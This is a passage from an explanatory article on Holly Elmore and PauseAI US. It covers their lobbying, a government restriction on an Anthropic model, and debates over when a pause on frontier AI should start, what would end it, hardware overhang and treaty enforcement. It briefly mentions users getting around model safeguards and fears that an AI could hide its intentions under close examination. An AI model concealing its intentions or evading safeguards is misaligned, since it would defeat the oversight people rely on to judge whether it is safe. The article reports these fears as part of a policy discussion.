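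Elmore also lost a close relationship over the dispute. By her account, Yudkowsky objected to her calling out company employees, compared it several times to executing prisoners of war, and told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement. She answered that the employees were not her prisoners and were building AI. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wants an international treaty, but Elmore says it has never supported PauseAI US. The two groups are among the few with this goal, but they work separately, at least partly because of her manner.

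### Calls to Congress and the move to Washington

PauseAI US meanwhile built up the grassroots lobbying it had described to donors in 2024. One of its main campaigns opposed federal pre-emption, which would stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws. The group says its supporters made 500 calls to help defeat it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #123* that the moratorium came close to passing until Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal over it. Five hundred calls would be about five per senator, so they could only have been a small part of the pressure. The group also asked supporters to call for New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models.

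Street protests continued. Elmore called a march in March 2026 the largest AI safety protest yet in the United States, though earlier ones had been small. Her own protests in San Francisco had drawn dozens of people at most.

By July 2026 most of the group's effort went into contact with legislators, and Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington, nearly two years after De Simone started work there. She told Shapira that the group increasingly existed to help constituents talk to their representatives, and that it made more and more sense for her to meet representatives too. She saw the move as part of "an exodus" of people who had stopped trying to deal with AI danger through the technology industry and turned to government. In a sense she was moving towards insider advocacy, though with voters behind her. She also welcomed, as a stopgap, a proposal in Congress to halt new data centres.

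On its donation page, PauseAI US now reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, up from an earlier count of 35. It has held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. If all the calls and emails had gone to Congress, each member would have received fewer than ten. In an appeal for $10,000 to buy proper campaign software, the group said it was tracking calls through a Google form.

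Around the start of 2026, Elmore put the group's annual budget at $440,000, well above what it spent in 2024, and hoped to raise $1 million to hire beyond a staff of three. She was also looking for allies outside effective altruism. In September 2026, her blog carried a podcast with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who wanted to pause OpenAI but was not ready to pause AI.

### The action against Fable

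Elmore was encouraged when the White House acted against Fable, a new Anthropic model, in mid-2026. She and Shapira say that shortly after Fable's release, the administration used an executive order and export controls to stop foreign nationals from using it. Elmore believed the real aim was to get the model withdrawn altogether. She thought this was an odd way to regulate AI and wished the government had investigated the danger much earlier, but she was glad it had acted.

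She argued that a company that calls its products dangerous can't complain when the government takes it at its word. Anthropic had said that Mythos, another of its models, was too dangerous to release, and then decided that safeguards would be enough, although users keep finding ways around such safeguards. She also thought the action had changed the minds of many people who had believed that nobody can stop a technology, because "as soon as the White House wanted to do it, they could."

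Shapira replied that Fable was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. He expected it to help people who defend computer systems more than people who attack them, and he thought the benefits of existing models were worth keeping even if building them had been reckless. Elmore said that a few days without disaster proved little, just as surviving many rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. She also wanted governments to practise stopping while they had little to lose by it, because a society that keeps moving closer to the danger may never turn back. Shapira largely came to agree with her on this point. He compared such a stop to refusing a drinker another glass even though the drinker might have driven home safely.

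The episode suggests that a determined government can restrict a frontier model quickly. But an order about who may use one company's model is much narrower than a pause, because it leaves that company and its rivals free to train new models. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Fable 5.2.

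## What a pause means, when it should start and what would end it

In a 2023 essay, Elmore asked for "a global, indefinite moratorium" on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed. Such a moratorium has no set end date, but unlike a permanent one, it can end. The open letter of March 2023 had called for a pause of at least six months.

In that essay and in her interviews with The Inside View and WXXI, Elmore argues that a pause is not a ban, though she never uses those words. She told The Inside View in early 2024 that a pause would ideally give people time to build AGI safely one day, and that she wanted both to save lives and to keep the chance of a "bigger, better future". She said she would stop campaigning if someone solved the safety problem.

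Elmore's pause could eventually end with AGI being built, but it might never end. When her interviewer asked about a pause of fifty years, she said that if there were no progress in that time, it would be clearer that people should stop for good. She prefers the word "pause", but when the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in the 2023 debate, she told him to put her under "stop", given how he had divided them.

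PauseAI Global takes much the same view in more hopeful language. PauseAI (2025) asks for "a temporary pause". The version from four months earlier, PauseAI (2024), did not contain the word "temporary", and it says that if the problem of controlling AI turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems.

Elmore is less exact about what would stop. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she limits the pause to models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Safety research and ordinary work on hardware and software could continue. But she adds that she cares about the outcome and would consider restricting hardware or algorithms too if a pause required it. London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?* quotes the PauseAI US website's summary of the proposal: "Don't build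 powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

### Why not wait?

Some people who accept the case for a pause want it to start later. They would let companies continue until superintelligence is close, then stop and study the models most like it. Alexander called a carefully timed halt a "surgical pause".

Elmore's essay gives three reasons against waiting until the brink to start a pause. Nobody knows where the brink is. A pause that began there would have no margin for error, because the first person to break it might produce a superintelligence. And campaigners can't time a pause precisely, because nobody can predict how long it will take to win one.

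"You pause FIRST, then sort out the technical details," Elmore wrote in a forum exchange. She had earlier told The Inside View that waiting is like planning to brake just before a cliff whose edge you can't see. She also rejects waiting for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm the public but not to end everything. There may not be one, and she thinks that even after an accident the response would depend on people who had organised beforehand. Meanwhile, the public grows attached to AI. When an update changed the chatbots in the companion app Replika, some users felt they had lost a partner.

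An anonymous contributor to the 2023 debate proposed a conditional pause instead. Regulators would set tests, and a company would have to stop when its model crossed a threshold. The threshold might be completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the tasks a model would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. Work could resume once the company showed that the danger would not arise.

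The contributor thought pausing at a later threshold had several advantages over stopping at GPT-4. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause. Clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to continue it. More people would support it, partly because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Regulators could set the threshold low to avoid stopping too late.

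A cautious threshold weakens Elmore's cliff argument, because regulators only have to set it somewhere short of the edge and don't need to know exactly where the edge is. They still need tests that detect the danger and governments that act on the results. One reply pointed out that arms-control treaties take years to negotiate, so diplomats would have to start long before any model failed a test. Elmore would accept something like a conditional pause as a compromise. She told The Inside View that a ban on models able to run a town by themselves would be a moderately good outcome, but she wouldn't campaign for it.

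Her argument about margins also has the awkward consequence that a pause can come too late. She told the Future of Life Institute that if AI were already "a hair's breadth" from danger, governments might do better to try other measures, because somebody could gather enough chips to break the pause and reach the dangerous level. GPT-4 was the frontier when she wrote her essay, and companies have since trained far more capable models. Her reasons still favour stopping now over stopping later, but the first implies that nobody could tell when it had become too late to pause.

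### Hardware overhang

A pause could also make the eventual restart more dangerous, a worry known as hardware overhang. Governments might limit the computing power that developers may use for training while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the limit ended, or somebody broke it, the next model could be far more capable than the last, and experience with older models would be a poor guide to it.

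Elmore's essay grants that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, and she told The Inside View that this was the most serious technical objection. One remedy she mentions is to raise the permitted computing power in small, scheduled steps, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla has called a "moving bright line".

Her main reply is that progress would slow during a pause. AI data centres buy most of the advanced chips, and manufacturers won't stockpile chips that nobody is buying. Investors would put their money elsewhere and engineers would take other jobs. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer suggested that gamers and cryptocurrency miners would keep demand up, she answered that "there's only so many Pixar movies and gaming PCs" to use the chips on.

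Elmore's reply is right about the chips that companies buy for training, but companies also need chips to run the models they already have. Her pause would leave those models in use, so much of the demand for chips would remain. Her reply is even weaker for algorithms, which a few people can improve without a large data centre. She acknowledges this and wants any law on a pause to provide for monitoring algorithms, even though that is harder than counting chips.

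### What would end it

For a long time Elmore declined to say what companies would have to do before a pause could end. She told the Future of Life Institute that "we don't owe it to companies" to supply criteria. In her view, companies owe everyone else a reasonable guarantee of safety. A commenter on *Is pausing AI possible* argued instead that any argument for a pause should include its "resume" conditions.

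The commenter has a point, since drug regulators can't know in advance which medicines will be safe, but they do tell companies what trials to run. Elmore came closest to naming such a test in The Inside View interview. She could imagine researchers learning to predict what a model would do from its weights, without running it, and she thought such a breakthrough might persuade her to stop campaigning. She refused to name a sum of money or a number of researchers that would be enough, because the research might only confirm that the problem has no solution.

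In March 2026 she gave WXXI a fuller answer. She wants the world to wait for scientific consensus that the next step is safe, and for democratic agreement about what that step will do to the world and the risk it involves. To illustrate the scientific standard, she recalled fears that an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create a black hole. She said CERN took the fears seriously and got the probability down to something like 10⁻²⁶, or one in a hundred trillion trillion. "That's the level of certainty that I would like about A.I. research," she said.

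AI researchers have no obvious way to reach that level. Physicists had a well-tested theory, and they knew that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, and no natural record to check it against. Elmore said in the same broadcast that assurances about superintelligence "might be impossible", and that if so, nobody should go ahead.

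She has also described another way a pause could end. She told the Future of Life Institute that people should first try everything to make AI safe, perhaps for a century. If a truly representative worldwide vote then chose to take the risk, she would feel much better about going ahead. This is a lower standard than CERN's because voters can accept a risk that scientists still think is serious. The 2026 version requires scientists and the public to agree, and it seems to allow some remaining risk, though she doesn't say how much.

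Elmore also does not settle who would judge. On WXXI she imagined an international institution in which every government has a say and can check the others, and she left the details to negotiators. They would have to decide whether scientists employed by AI companies count towards the consensus, and how people in countries without free elections could give democratic consent.

Scientists and the public may also disagree about whether AI is safe. A commenter on Elmore's 2023 essay cited a survey of 20 countries. In almost all of them, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite decades of research and a scientific consensus that it is safe. If opinion about AI followed the same course, a pause could continue long after scientists were satisfied.

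### Moratoriums that never lift

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued that it is normal for moratoriums to become indefinite. Some end quickly, such as the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, but others become law. Countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1958 and wrote the halt into a treaty in 1963. In 2011 Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett also included the moratoriums on human cloning in this group, since it is unclear whether they will ever be lifted.

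He expected an AI pause to go the same way if companies had to prove their systems safe. Many people fear that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that anyone could rule this out within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", without a breakthrough in reading models' inner workings. Overhang would make people more reluctant to end a pause, because the longer it lasted, the bigger the jump they would expect when it ended.

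Elmore uses the cloning example to make the opposite point. When a WXXI listener asked whether any law had ever come before the harm, she named the moratorium on human cloning. She said people had the technology and decided through diplomacy not to use it. She considers the moratorium a success because it has lasted, which is what worries Barnett. The example is weak support for either of them, however, because few people want to clone a human being and there is little money in it, whereas companies and governments badly want more capable AI. An AI moratorium would be harder to maintain, and far more people would press for its end.

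Barnett also worried about what it would take to enforce a long pause. He estimated that developers might eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the price of chips by 1,000%, technical progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms improve even faster, often through small experiments and published ideas. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state.

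David Manheim, who had argued for a moratorium in the same debate, replied that a pause need not cover all AI. Governments banned nuclear test explosions without banning nuclear power, and they could likewise permit particular AI systems once experts had found them safe. Another commenter thought that states would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. If so, Barnett's two fears are unlikely to both come true, because a pause that needed a police state would probably collapse before it became permanent, though it might also collapse before anyone had made AI safe.

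### The treaty

Elmore's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. She told the Future of Life Institute that AI might need stricter enforcement, because it is harder to know who is developing it.

Chips would play the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of them, and Elmore told WXXI that TSMC alone makes 90% of them, while Nvidia controls most of the supply. The data centres that hold them are large enough to see from space. PauseAI US also advocates government regulation of chips, according to its profile on Points of Light, a volunteering site.

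PauseAI Global's 2024 proposal is more detailed. Every UN member state would sign a treaty creating an agency like the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval to train models above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and to release them. Nobody could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety. This restriction would cover any model that had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or was expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. To catch violations, the agency would track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers.

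*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a similar treaty, based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

PauseAI's proposal also shares some of Barnett's expectations, including that anyone could eventually train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. PauseAI therefore wants governments to consider slowing the improvement of chips and limiting the publication of training algorithms, with methods like those used against illegal pornography. These measures fall well short of a police state, but they go much further than rules for a handful of companies.

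Elmore isn't committed to these details. She told WXXI that published proposals show a pause is feasible, and that governments would negotiate the actual terms. PauseAI Global also no longer speaks for her group. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* announced in 2026 that PauseAI Global had cut ties, arguing that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to non-violence.

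### Should one country go first?

In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI says that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" pause now, but that nobody can expect a country to hold back for long while others race ahead. Elmore has written that PauseAI does not advocate a pause by one country, though she personally thinks one would make the world safer. She believes every developer has a moral duty to stop, whatever the others do. She also argues that if the United States paused, foreign companies would have less American research to copy, and that it must be willing to go first if it wants China's trust.

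Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, thinks that an American pause without a firm agreement would increase the danger. The pause would shrink the American lead, and in a closer race both sides would have less time to spend on safety when the most dangerous systems arrive. He compared it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once and exposing itself to extortion by Russia and China. He is more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers.

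Another participant in the exchange suggested that China might respond to an American pause by slowing down too, either because it felt less need to hurry or because it had been copying American models. Shulman saw some truth in the point about copying, but thought the gap would still close and that most of the slowdown would come early, when it matters less. Who is right depends largely on how well Chinese companies could manage on their own. Either way, Shulman's advice that campaigners ask what an intermediate step would do if the treaty never came still holds. Elmore tells people who worry about China that failing to pause would only mean dying earlier, but this assumes that racing ahead is certain to end in disaster.

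### Bans that can end

Some proposals use harsher words than "pause" but would stop less AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, with support from AI researchers, religious leaders, national security staff and actors. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Five months later Elmore gave WXXI almost the same two conditions for ending a pause. The Statement prohibits only superintelligence, so companies could keep training better models that fall short of it, while Elmore's pause would stop that training now.

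Stop AI, whose founders Elmore expelled over their tactics, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Even PauseAI Global sometimes talks of a ban. One version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that since treaties have banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, "we can also ban superhuman AI".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a halt to new data centres. Elmore supports it because companies need many more chips for each new generation of models, and a halt would give a slow-moving government time to catch up. She told WXXI that it could be "a good stopgap measure", but that she ultimately wants a worldwide agreement to limit hardware for safety. If only one country halted construction, companies could still train new models in their existing data centres and build more abroad.
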